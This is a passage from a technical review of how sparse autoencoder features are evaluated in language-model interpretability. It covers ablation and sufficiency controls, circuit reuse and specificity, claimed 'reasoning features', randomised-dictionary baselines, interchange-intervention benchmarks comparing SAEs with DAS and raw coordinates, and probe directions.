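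These runs used the SAE's reconstruction at every token, without adding back the reconstruction error. The model still counted correctly, so the count must have passed through the dictionary, presumably in other features. The feature described the text correctly, but the model did not depend on it. Menon and colleagues propose adding a term to the SAE's training objective that rewards causal features, and report promising early results on the same artificial languages.

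When an ablation has an effect, researchers should check whether ablating a random set would have the same effect. The random set should match the component in size and type, and preferably in strength. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a good example in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They study whether a model's written reasoning engages the same features as its direct answer. They run the model on a question with and without the reasoning, and collect the features active at the answer position in both runs. They subtract these shared features from the direct run, keeping the error, and measure how much the probability of the answer falls.

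The controls are random sets of the same number of features. One is sampled from features active in only one of the two runs, another from features active only in the direct run, and a third also matches the size of the vector that the ablation removes. Across five models and four datasets, ablating the shared features caused a large fall, while ablating the random sets caused almost none. The effect therefore does not come simply from removing that many features or from making a change of that size.

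Ablating the strongest features in the direct run lowered the probability slightly more than ablating the same number of shared features. A researcher who ignored the written reasoning and picked the strongest features would therefore have found an equally important set. The shared set may also include features that fire whenever the model is about to answer any question, which a comparison with random sets cannot detect.

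Overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of the size of the causal effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8 per cent more likely than average to have an above-median effect.

### Testing sufficiency

A sufficiency test keeps the component and removes everything else. Marks and colleagues score the faithfulness of circuits this way. The result means little unless the researcher also reports the component's size, because the whole model is always sufficient.

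Makelov and colleagues apply the test to dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. To find out how well any dictionary could do, they built one from labels, with a direction for each name in each role and for each order of the names. Each direction is the average activation over prompts with that property, minus the overall average. With only three active features per activation, this dictionary approximated the activations well enough for the model to do the task. SAEs trained on the same kind of prompt did significantly worse, and SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. The labelled dictionary therefore shows that these activations have a sparse description that the SAEs did not learn. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might close part of the gap.

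### Unrelated tasks and recurrence

Circuit studies usually test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for one task. Li and Subramani also test whether the circuit recurs across examples and whether it is specific to its task. They use six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name-completion task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard science questions. Their five main models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, have 2 to 4 billion parameters.

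For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they score every unit by its estimated effect on the answer and keep the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains the units that appear in at least half of these. Reuse measures how much of each prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they ablate each task's circuit and test the model on 200 new prompts for every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ when they ablate the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

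$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

For example, if ablating the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by an average of 55, the gap is 5 points. A gap near zero means the task depends no more on its own circuit than on the circuits of other tasks.

Li and Subramani ran the analysis on heads and whole MLP blocks, and again on the neurons inside those blocks. They scored the units with both EAP-IG (a form of integrated gradients) and RelP. The table shows median reuse and the average specificity gap in percentage points.

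| Units | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Gap, EAP-IG | Gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur across prompts but are barely specific to their task, while neuron circuits are specific but hardly recur. Ablating either kind usually did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type, so comparing against random sets alone would not have revealed either problem.

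The size of the circuits explains part of the result for heads and MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the EAP-IG circuit for a single addition problem contained an average of 23.7 of them. Zeroing nearly every MLP block would damage almost any task, so the lack of specificity is unsurprising. A circuit this large also leaves too few MLP blocks outside it for a properly matched random set. RelP's circuits include more attention heads, and the gap there averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three.

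Removing the overlap between circuits did not isolate the task-specific part. Li and Subramani ablated only the components that belong to one task's circuit but not to another's. For every task except addition, this damaged other tasks about as much as the target task, or more. For addition, it removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition itself and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three attention heads mainly attends to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. Such components may be worth studying, but finding them in a circuit for addition reveals little about how the model adds.

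The scoring method affected the circuit more than the task did. For the same task, the components that EAP-IG and RelP selected had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

### Do SAE features avoid the trade-off?

Each SAE feature is supposed to stand for a single concept, so we might expect features to be both specific and recurrent. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 features for the residual stream after each layer. They computed the SAE error on the original prompt and held it fixed.

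The feature circuits behaved much like neuron circuits. Average reuse was 17.3 per cent for features and 9.4 per cent for neurons, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for heads and MLP blocks. Most of the difference between features and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41 per cent for features and 4 per cent for neurons. The specificity gap, given here as a percentage of each task's original accuracy, was 28.3 for features, 29.7 for neurons and −0.2 for heads and MLP blocks. Feature circuits had one clear advantage in being smaller, with an average of 226 features per task, compared with 2,242 neurons.

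Even these specific circuits were not cleanly separate. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed all the accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of it on the colour and science questions, but ablating another task's circuit also removed 26 to 31 per cent of the accuracy on these tasks.

A circuit can recur across prompts without being needed for the behaviour, as happened in the name-completion task. Ablating all 256 features in that task's circuit left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each prompt's own top features reduced the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick the name differ from prompt to prompt.

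Low reuse need not be a defect, then. If the answer is "Mary" on one prompt and "John" on another, a good account of the task would include different name features for each. Testing whether features with the same role recur would be more informative, but this requires grouping the features first. With wider dictionaries of 65,000 features per layer, reuse stayed the same on two of the three tasks tested and fell slightly on the third, addition.

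The dictionaries also left up to 53 per cent of the variance unexplained on these prompts. The ablations never removed this error or any information in it, which could make the feature circuits look less important than the concepts they represent. These results come from one small model and tasks with short answers, so larger models or longer tasks could give different results.

### Reworded prompts and the search for reasoning features

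A feature that detects a phrase rather than the claimed concept will still pass a test on held-out prompts if they contain that phrase. A stricter test rewords the prompts without changing their meaning, and also places the original phrase in text with a different meaning. For example, a supposed "reasoning feature" may only detect phrases that are common in reasoning text.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for such features in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason at length before answering. They chose ten words that are common in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, but rarer in ordinary solutions to the same problems. Such models often write words like "maybe", "but" and "wait" when they hesitate or reconsider. The researchers then scored each of the 65,536 features in an SAE by how much of its activation falls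 near the ten words:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

$\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the feature's average activation from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.2 per cent of all activation near the words and 0.05 per cent elsewhere, and $H_i$ is 0.5. Its score is 0.2 × 0.62 − 0.05, or about 0.07 per cent.

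Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 of them represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. When they amplified one of these, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent. Other features raised scores by smaller amounts on two other benchmarks, and several made the reasoning longer. The researchers describe these results as causal evidence that the features are responsible for reasoning.

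The steering results are weaker than they look. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the largest gain is four more correct answers. The researchers tried all 46 features on MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, and kept the nine that did best, so the gains on MATH-500 partly reflect that selection. They compared steering only with no steering, not with amplifying random features of similar strength. The feature with the largest gain on AIME also made the reasoning slightly shorter, which does not fit the simple explanation that it makes the model think for longer.

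Galichin and colleagues also compared SAEs trained at different stages. None of the 46 features appeared in an SAE trained on the original Llama model and ordinary text, and only 4 per cent appeared after further training on reasoning text. Between 51 and 60 per cent appeared once the SAE was trained on the reasoning model as well, depending on the order of the changes. This is better evidence that the features are connected with reasoning training. But the 46 came from an SAE trained on the same reasoning model with much the same reasoning text, so features of any kind might be most likely to reappear at that last stage. A comparison with randomly chosen features would show whether reasoning features follow a different pattern.

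Ma and colleagues test directly whether features respond to wording, by inserting a feature's trigger words into ordinary text and by rewording genuine reasoning. In one setting, which uses the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained, 77 of the top 100 features responded to the inserted words on one dataset and 59 on the other. Across the study's main settings, 248 features did not respond, and Ma and colleagues searched for counterexamples to the claim that these detect reasoning. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it drove the feature above half its highest activation on reasoning text, and reworded reasoning counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature.

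Many of the 248 features responded to a style of writing. Some fired on openings such as "Let's break down", and others on formal phrases such as "The problem asks". Steering did not support the reasoning interpretation either. Ma and colleagues amplified the three top-ranked features in one layer of Gemma 3 12B. On AIME, the score fell from 26.7 per cent to 20.0 per cent for one feature and 10.0 per cent for another, and stayed the same for the third. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell for all three.

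Ma and colleagues selected their candidates by a different score and did not retest the 46 features, so their result does not directly refute the claim about those features. But ReasonScore is designed to select features that are active around a short list of words, which makes it especially open to the same objection. It would also help to have a language model search for counterexamples to a feature with an undisputed meaning, such as Arabic script. If that feature failed too, the criteria would be too strict for the test to be very informative about reasoning.

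So far, the evidence does not support calling any of these individual features a reasoning feature. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) still uses the original interpretation, citing ReasonScore as direct evidence that sparse features can reveal a model's internal reasoning.

### Running the pipeline on a randomised dictionary

Galichin and several of the same colleagues later worked on a more general test, which measures how well a partly random dictionary would score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) begin with artificial data whose true features they know. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation vector from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct sparsity and number of features.

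When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, but the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while the other three recovered almost none and still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. The directions could therefore be recovered, at least in that case, but reconstruction quality did not show which SAEs had recovered them.

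Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so on real models Korznikov and colleagues compare trained SAEs with versions that have a random part. One version fixes the decoder directions at random values, and another does the same for the encoder. A third lets each decoder direction move during training but keeps its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table shows the results for a BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single feature, where chance is 0.5. The editing score is the average of the Cause and Isolate scores from RAVEL.

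| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the interpretability test, a language model used automatically generated labels to predict which texts would activate each feature. Its predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent of the time for the version whose decoder stayed near its random initial values.

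These results show that a respectable score on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Among 73,728 features, some will match a given concept by chance. A score needs a random baseline for comparison, and most published scores lack one.

In 30 comparisons with random versions across three model layers, the trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. The headline comparison takes the best random version for each measure, but no single version matched the trained SAE on every measure. The results therefore do not show that random features are as good as trained ones.

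The partly random versions also learn more than their names suggest. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when a feature fires, which is determined by the encoder, and two of the three versions have a fully trained encoder. With a random encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. A decoder that stays near its random starting point can also behave quite differently from a random one. A vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 along a new, learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues prove that such a vector almost certainly cannot come close to a given true feature, but it can still have a large component along one. When they raised the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the largest possible learned component to 0.31, the editing score fell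 from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637.

The editing scores at the other two places tested are hard to interpret. Trained and partly random SAEs both scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and an edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, because its Cause score would be 0 and its Isolate score 1. The trained SAEs barely passed the test at those places, so it is not surprising that the partly random ones scored about the same.

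Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not judging SAEs themselves. It is still unknown how many features in a real dictionary match something the model uses. Tests on the artificial data cannot settle this, because its directions occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in text. TopK's advantage on the artificial data also did not carry over to Gemma 2 2B, where its partly random versions again came close to the trained one.

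Researchers can also randomise the language model instead of the dictionary. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Korznikov and colleagues, found that SAEs can produce interpretable features even from transformers with random weights. One likely reason is that text has structure of its own. A random model still gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find a feature for a word or a group of words that occur together. An interpretable feature may therefore reflect the SAE's training text rather than anything the model has learned. Training a second SAE on a randomly initialised copy of the model gives a baseline for how many interpretable features to expect from the text alone.

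A demanding test on one task can distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. Makelov and colleagues swapped a few features to try to change the name a model would give. SAEs trained on prompts for this task did much better than versions with fixed random decoders. SAEs trained on general web text, the kind most researchers use, did only about as well as the random versions, and often needed changes to 32 or more features to have a clear effect.

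## Locating a known variable: features against raw activations

An SAE can beat a random dictionary and still be no better than the raw activations for locating a concept in a model. To compare the two, researchers choose a variable that the model ought to compute, such as the carry in an addition, and test which method best identifies the part of the activation vector that holds it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on several tasks and models in *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark).

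### Moving a carry from one sum to another

The comparison starts from a causal model, a small explicit algorithm that might describe how the language model solves the task. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory for comparing such an algorithm with a model. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues propose the method taught in schools, which adds the ones digits, carries 1 if their sum exceeds 9, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. In 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, they sum to 7, so the carry is 0.

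Changing only the carry in 17 + 25 from 1 to 0 changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32, because the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. If part of the language model's activation vector holds the carry, changing that part should have the same effect. To test this, the experimenter runs the model on 30 + 47, which has no carry, copies the chosen part of the vector into the run on 17 + 25, and checks whether the model answers 32. Researchers call this form of activation patching an interchange intervention.

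The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of prompt pairs on which the language model and the causal model give the same answer after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,c) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[N_{c \to b}(b) = H_{c \to b}(b)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $b$ is the prompt being edited, and $c$ is the prompt that supplies the new value. $N_{c \to b}$ is the language model after the swap, and $H_{c \to b}$ is the causal model after the matching change to its variable. The benchmark uses only pairs where the unedited model answers both prompts correctly.

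### Five ways to choose the part

The crudest way to transfer the variable between the two activation vectors, $h_b$ and $h_c$, is to replace all of $h_b$ with $h_c$. This needs no training, but it also transfers everything else in $h_c$.

Desiderata-based masking (DBM, also called differential binary masking) learns which coordinates to swap. It gives each coordinate a number in a mask $m$ and computes

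$$h' = (1 - m) \odot h_b + m \odot h_c$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Training adjusts the mask so that the language model gives the causal model's answer after the swap, and gradually pushes each entry towards 0 or 1.

The same kind of mask can also select among other units, such as SAE features or the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.

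Distributed alignment search (DAS) has no fixed list to select from. It learns $k$ perpendicular directions $u_j$, each of length 1, and swaps only what lies along them:

$$h' = h_b + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(u_j \cdot (h_c - h_b)\big)\, u_j$$

Suppose the carry lies along (0.6, 0.8), with strength 5 when there is a carry and 0 when there isn't, and something else the model needs lies along (−0.8, 0.6). Let $h_b$ be (−5, 10), with strengths 5 and 10 along these directions, and let $h_c$ be (−4, 3), with strengths 0 and 5. Swapping the carry strength of $h_c$ into $h_b$ gives (−8, 6), which removes the carry and leaves the other strength at 10. No mask over the two coordinates can do this. Swapping in only the second coordinate gives (−5, 3), which reduces the carry strength to −0.6, close to zero, but also cuts the other strength to 5.8.

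In this comparison, SAEs and PCA learn their directions without supervision, but the mask applied to those directions is trained on the same answers as DAS.

| Method | Where the directions come from | What the causal model's answers are for |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | No directions needed | Nothing |
| Mask on raw coordinates (DBM) | The model's own coordinates | Training the mask |
| Mask on principal components | Unlabelled activations | Training the mask |
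| Mask on SAE features | Unlabelled activations | Training the mask |
| DAS | Training on the task itself | Training the directions |

On most tasks, Mueller and colleagues also try a few token positions for every method and keep the best one at each layer.

Replacing the activation with a poor reconstruction could make the comparison unfair to SAEs. According to its appendix, the benchmark avoids this by keeping the SAE error of the prompt being edited in every SAE swap, as in the patching experiment by Cunningham and colleagues. Any part of the old carry that is in the error therefore remains after the swap, whereas raw coordinates and principal components have no such error.

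### Results across the tasks

Two of the tasks use multiple-choice questions. In one, the prompt contains the answer ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"). The other uses the easier school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The causal model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. Suppose one prompt labels its options A to D and the fourth is correct, while another labels them P to S and the second is correct. Copying the position from the second prompt into the first should produce B, while copying the letter should produce Q. A method has to separate position from letter to pass both tests.

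The table gives IIA in per cent for selected results, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The continent, country and language rows use city prompts from RAVEL.

| Variable and model | Whole vector | Raw coordinates | PCA | SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option position, Gemma 2 2B | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) |
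| Option position, Llama 3.1 8B | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Answer letter, Gemma 2 2B | 61 (100) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 95 (97) |
| ARC option position, Llama 3.1 8B | 47 (72) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 74 (84) |
| Continent, Gemma 2 2B | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) |
| Country, Gemma 2 2B | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 57 (67) |
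| Language, Llama 3.1 8B | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |
| Carry, Gemma 2 2B | 29 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) |
| Carry, Llama 3.1 8B | 35 (45) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) |

SAE features had a lower average than raw coordinates in all 16 combinations of model and variable with an SAE score in the full results. The gap ranged from 1 to 14 percentage points, with a mean of about 7. At the best layer, SAE features scored higher than raw coordinates in three combinations, by one point each. DAS had the highest average in every case except the carry in Gemma, as expected, since it is the only method that builds its directions for the variable.

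SAE features look useful compared with swapping the whole vector. On average, they did better in 15 of the 16 cases and tied in the other. But at the best layer, the whole vector did better on all eight multiple-choice variables. For the answer letter, this is because the vector at the last token of the last layer is about to be turned into the answer, so replacing all of it is guaranteed to work. A mask that selected every SAE feature there would do the same, except that it would leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. When SAE features reach only 90 per cent on a variable where the whole vector reaches 100, either the error holds some of the answer or training failed to find a good mask.

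In Mueller and colleagues' results, SAE features had a higher average than principal components in 10 of the 16 cases, including all six for cities. Their description of SAE features as the worst option apart from the whole vector is therefore harsher than their results justify.

A shortage of training examples may explain part of the gap between SAE features and raw coordinates. Training a mask over SAE features means learning at least 16,000 entries, against a few thousand for raw coordinates, and the box-colour task has only about 100 examples. On the city task, which has far more data, the gap shrinks to between 1 and 4 points. But the gap on ARC, which has over 2,000 training questions, is as wide as on the box-colour task, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain it. Mueller and colleagues also didn't tune any method's settings thoroughly.

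### A carry that may not exist

Nothing located the carry well. The scores for Gemma are at chance, and those for Llama show only faint signs of success.

The appendix shows how the wrong choice of prompt pairs could have hidden this failure. Some pairs differ in the carry but have the same tens digits in their operands, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Copying the carry of 0 from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 92 to 82, but so should copying the finished tens digit, 8. On such pairs, both DAS and the whole vector seemed to find the carry in Llama's middle layers. Other pairs distinguish the two explanations. Copying the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 gives 32, while copying the tens digit gives 72. On randomly chosen pairs like these, the apparent success of both methods disappeared.

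The models may not compute a separate carry when they add. Lindsey and colleagues traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum, with no obvious need for a separate carry. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that the carry could be represented non-linearly, in a form that none of their methods can isolate. Low scores across every method are better evidence about the proposed addition algorithm than about SAEs.

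### Cities and their attributes

Huang and colleagues had run a similar comparison on Llama 2 7B in 2024, using RAVEL's average of the Cause and Isolate scores. On entities not seen in training, SAE features scored 48.6 per cent, above principal components (39.5) and the whole vector (40.5) but below a mask on raw coordinates (52.2) and DAS (56.5). DAS scored 60.1 when it was also trained to leave attributes other than the target unchanged.

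The 2024 comparison was less favourable to SAEs than the later benchmark. Huang and colleagues chose SAE features and principal components using a classifier that predicts the attribute, without considering the effect of a swap. They also rebuilt the activation from the decoder alone, leaving out the SAE error, and warn that the method becomes less faithful as this error grows. The later benchmark fixed both problems, but SAE features still trailed.

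Some attributes were hard to isolate with any method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude were equally hard to separate. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than the methods.

These scores have a floor, as the editing scores of random dictionaries do, because a swap that changes nothing already gets at least half of the benchmark's city prompts right. Layer-by-layer results in *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) suggest where it lies. In Llama's last layer, SAE features and raw coordinates both score 50.7 per cent for country and 55.9 per cent for language, probably because both masks have learned to change nothing. The floor for language is presumably higher because some pairs of cities share a language. The best SAE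 score for language in Llama, 56.8 per cent, is hardly a success, since it is only 0.9 points above the floor, while the best score for raw coordinates is about 7 points above it and the best for DAS is about 13.

### Regions instead of directions

Shafran and colleagues suspect that the trouble with SAEs lies in using a single list of directions for the whole activation space. They use a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which divides the space into regions and gives each one its own centre and a few directions of its own:

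$$x \approx \mu_k + W_k z$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are that region's directions, and $z$ gives the activation's position along each direction. Fitting an MFA requires no labels. For the benchmark, the researchers find the most likely region for an activation, then train a mask that selects among the region's identity and the local coordinates.

They tested MFA on the option position and the three city attributes, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At the best layer, MFA beat SAE features in all eight cases, by 4 to 15 points, and beat raw coordinates in five. It beat DAS only on continent, by 1.5 points in Gemma and 0.5 in Llama. On option position it was far behind DAS, scoring 80.2 per cent in Gemma against 92.0 for DAS, and 70.5 in Llama against 91.7.

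The comparison with SAEs is uneven because Shafran and colleagues fitted MFA to the benchmark's own training prompts and reported the best of several settings, while the SAEs had learned from general text. An SAE trained on city prompts might also have done better. A single factor analysis, which uses one set of directions for the whole space, matched MFA on cities, so MFA's advantage there doesn't come from having many regions. Regions did matter for option position, where the single analysis scored about 35 per cent in both models, but MFA failed to beat raw coordinates on that task.

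Directions fitted without labels also seem to capture most of what DAS finds for option position and answer letter, provided that the researcher selects them well. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) repeated the box-colour task on Gemma 2 2B with a method that trains neither a mask nor directions. The method records how each candidate swap changes the language model's output and how changing each variable changes the causal model's output, then matches the two sets of changes. With principal components as the candidates, it came within 3.5 points of DAS.

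### Locators that can build the variable themselves

The highest city scores in the benchmark's later results come from extensions of DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that used the benchmark. One team entered this part of the competition, with two methods that add non-linear steps to DAS, and nobody entered a new method based on SAEs. The first method passes the learned features through a tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, and the second adds a small neural network during training. For the country attribute in Llama, both raised the average from 58 to 70 per cent. For option position, the version with the network raised it from 77 to 81. The tanh version did not improve on plain DAS for the carry, scoring 53 per cent against 54.

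Arad and colleagues warn that the extra flexibility may let the locator learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, under fairly weak assumptions it can align any network with any algorithm for the task.

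A flexible enough map could pass the swap test perfectly by doing the arithmetic itself. Suppose every sum gives the model a different activation vector. The map can then act as a lookup table. For 17 + 25, it stores "carry 1" in one slot and the rest of the information in another. For 30 + 47, it does the same with "carry 0". Swapping the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 leaves the slots holding "carry 0" and the rest of 17 + 25. No real prompt produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into whatever activation makes the model output 32, the answer the test expects.

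Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this problem in practice. With non-linear maps, they reached 100 per cent IIA on the name-completion task in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing about names. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. However, the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as training went on, which did distinguish trained models from random ones.

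The proof doesn't apply to linear maps, so it doesn't rule out masks or ordinary DAS, but they have a weaker form of the same problem. In the two-dimensional illusion described at the start, swapping along a direction can change the output through a coordinate the model doesn't normally use for the concept, and DAS searches for any direction that produces the intended change. DAS also has more freedom when it can use more directions. The benchmark allows it 16 for option position but half the dimensions of the residual stream for the answer letter. A useful control would be to train the same locator on a copy of the model with random weights and measure how much of the score remains.

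MFA falls in between. Assigning an activation to a region is a non-linear step, but Shafran and colleagues fit the regions without reference to the variable, so the fitting cannot build it in. SAE encoders are also non-linear and also trained without reference to the variable. Both methods therefore have an advantage over non-linear versions of DAS that the benchmark's score does not measure.

### Fewer labels

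DAS needs the right answer for every swapped pair, which normally means writing out the whole algorithm in advance. Muratore and Mathis (2026) remove most of that work in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. The researcher lists the answers the variable can lead to and specifies how a swap should move the model between them. For option position, the list is the four labels in the order they appear, and the rule is that the edited prompt should take on the other prompt's position.

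The training targets come from the model's own probabilities for the answer labels. For example, if the model gives the second label a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three 0.05, dividing by the total of 0.85 gives 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. Training then searches for a small set of directions for which a swap gives the edited prompt the other prompt's distribution over positions. The pairs can be random, and the correct answers don't need to be known.

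This method matched supervised alignment on the benchmark with the same amount of data and training. On science questions, it also tracked the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, better than directions trained on the correct answers did. This matters because localisation aims to find what the model computes rather than what it should have computed. Muratore and Mathis keep their map linear, partly because of Sutter and colleagues' result.

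The researcher still has to know the variable. For the carry, they have to solve the addition before they can list the two possible answers (the sum with a carry and the sum without one).

### What the contest leaves out

All these methods start with a named variable and a way to tell whether a swap has worked. An SAE's main attraction is that it can supply candidates before anyone has named a variable, whereas DAS needs a hypothesis to start. The benchmark doesn't test this advantage, so Mueller and colleagues question the usefulness of SAEs only for known causal variables.

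The benchmark also doesn't measure whether a person can understand the components a method finds. It trains masks without penalizing their size, so a winning mask may cover hundreds of raw coordinates that mean nothing individually. A mask over SAE features may be just as large. If the benchmark limited each method to, say, ten units, the ranking could be different, because one SAE feature can represent a concept that is spread over many coordinates. On this evidence, a researcher who only wants to change a known variable has little reason to start with an SAE. The scores don't show which method is better for a researcher who wants a short list of interpretable components.

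## Detecting and steering concepts: features against raw directions

Researchers often want only to detect a concept in a text, such as a harmful request, or to steer the model towards it. Neither task needs a causal model like the one for carrying a digit. A single direction, computed from the raw activations on some texts with the concept and some without, can be used for either. Computing it takes almost no compute, so SAE features are worth using for these tasks only if they offer something the direction does not.

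### Two directions from labelled examples

The simplest direction is the difference in means. If $P$ is the set of activation vectors from texts with the concept and $N$ the set from texts without it, the direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} x - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} x$$

A linear probe instead learns a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ that separate the two sets. It usually takes the form of logistic regression, which gives each activation a probability of containing the concept:

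$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to maximise the probability of the correct labels. We can then use either direction to detect the concept, by computing the inner product $v \cdot x$ or $w \cdot x$. We can also use either one to steer the model, by replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$ or $x + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

The difference in means picks up everything that differs between the two sets of texts. Suppose complaints add 4 along (1,0) and exclamation marks add 5 along (0,1), and that exclamation marks appear in 90 per cent of the complaints and 10 per cent of the other texts. The average is (4,4.5) for the complaints and (0,0.5) for the other texts. The difference is (4,4), so steering with it promotes exclamation marks as much as complaints.

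AUC, the usual measure of detection, would not reveal the problem. It is the chance that a detector scores a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The direction (4,4) goes wrong only when a complaint without exclamation marks is paired with a non-complaint that has them. This happens in 1 per cent of pairs, so its AUC is 0.99. On new data where only the non-complaints have exclamation marks, it would rank every pair the wrong way round.

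A probe does better here if the training set contains at least one exception, because then only the first coordinate separates the classes cleanly. With ten texts of each kind, there is a 12 per cent chance of no exceptions, in which case the probe would also mix the two concepts.

If an SAE had separate features along (1,0) and (0,1), both would activate differently on the two sets. The researcher could read their labels, drop the one for exclamation marks and steer with the other. The SAE can help here because it learned its directions from a much larger collection of text, where the two concepts may be less closely tied. If they nearly always occurred together there too, the sparsity penalty would favour one combined feature. The separation also fails if the concept is in the SAE error, or if the researcher doesn't realise that one of the features is unwanted. A researcher who already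 suspects exclamation marks doesn't need an SAE, since balancing them across the two sets gives a difference of (4,0).

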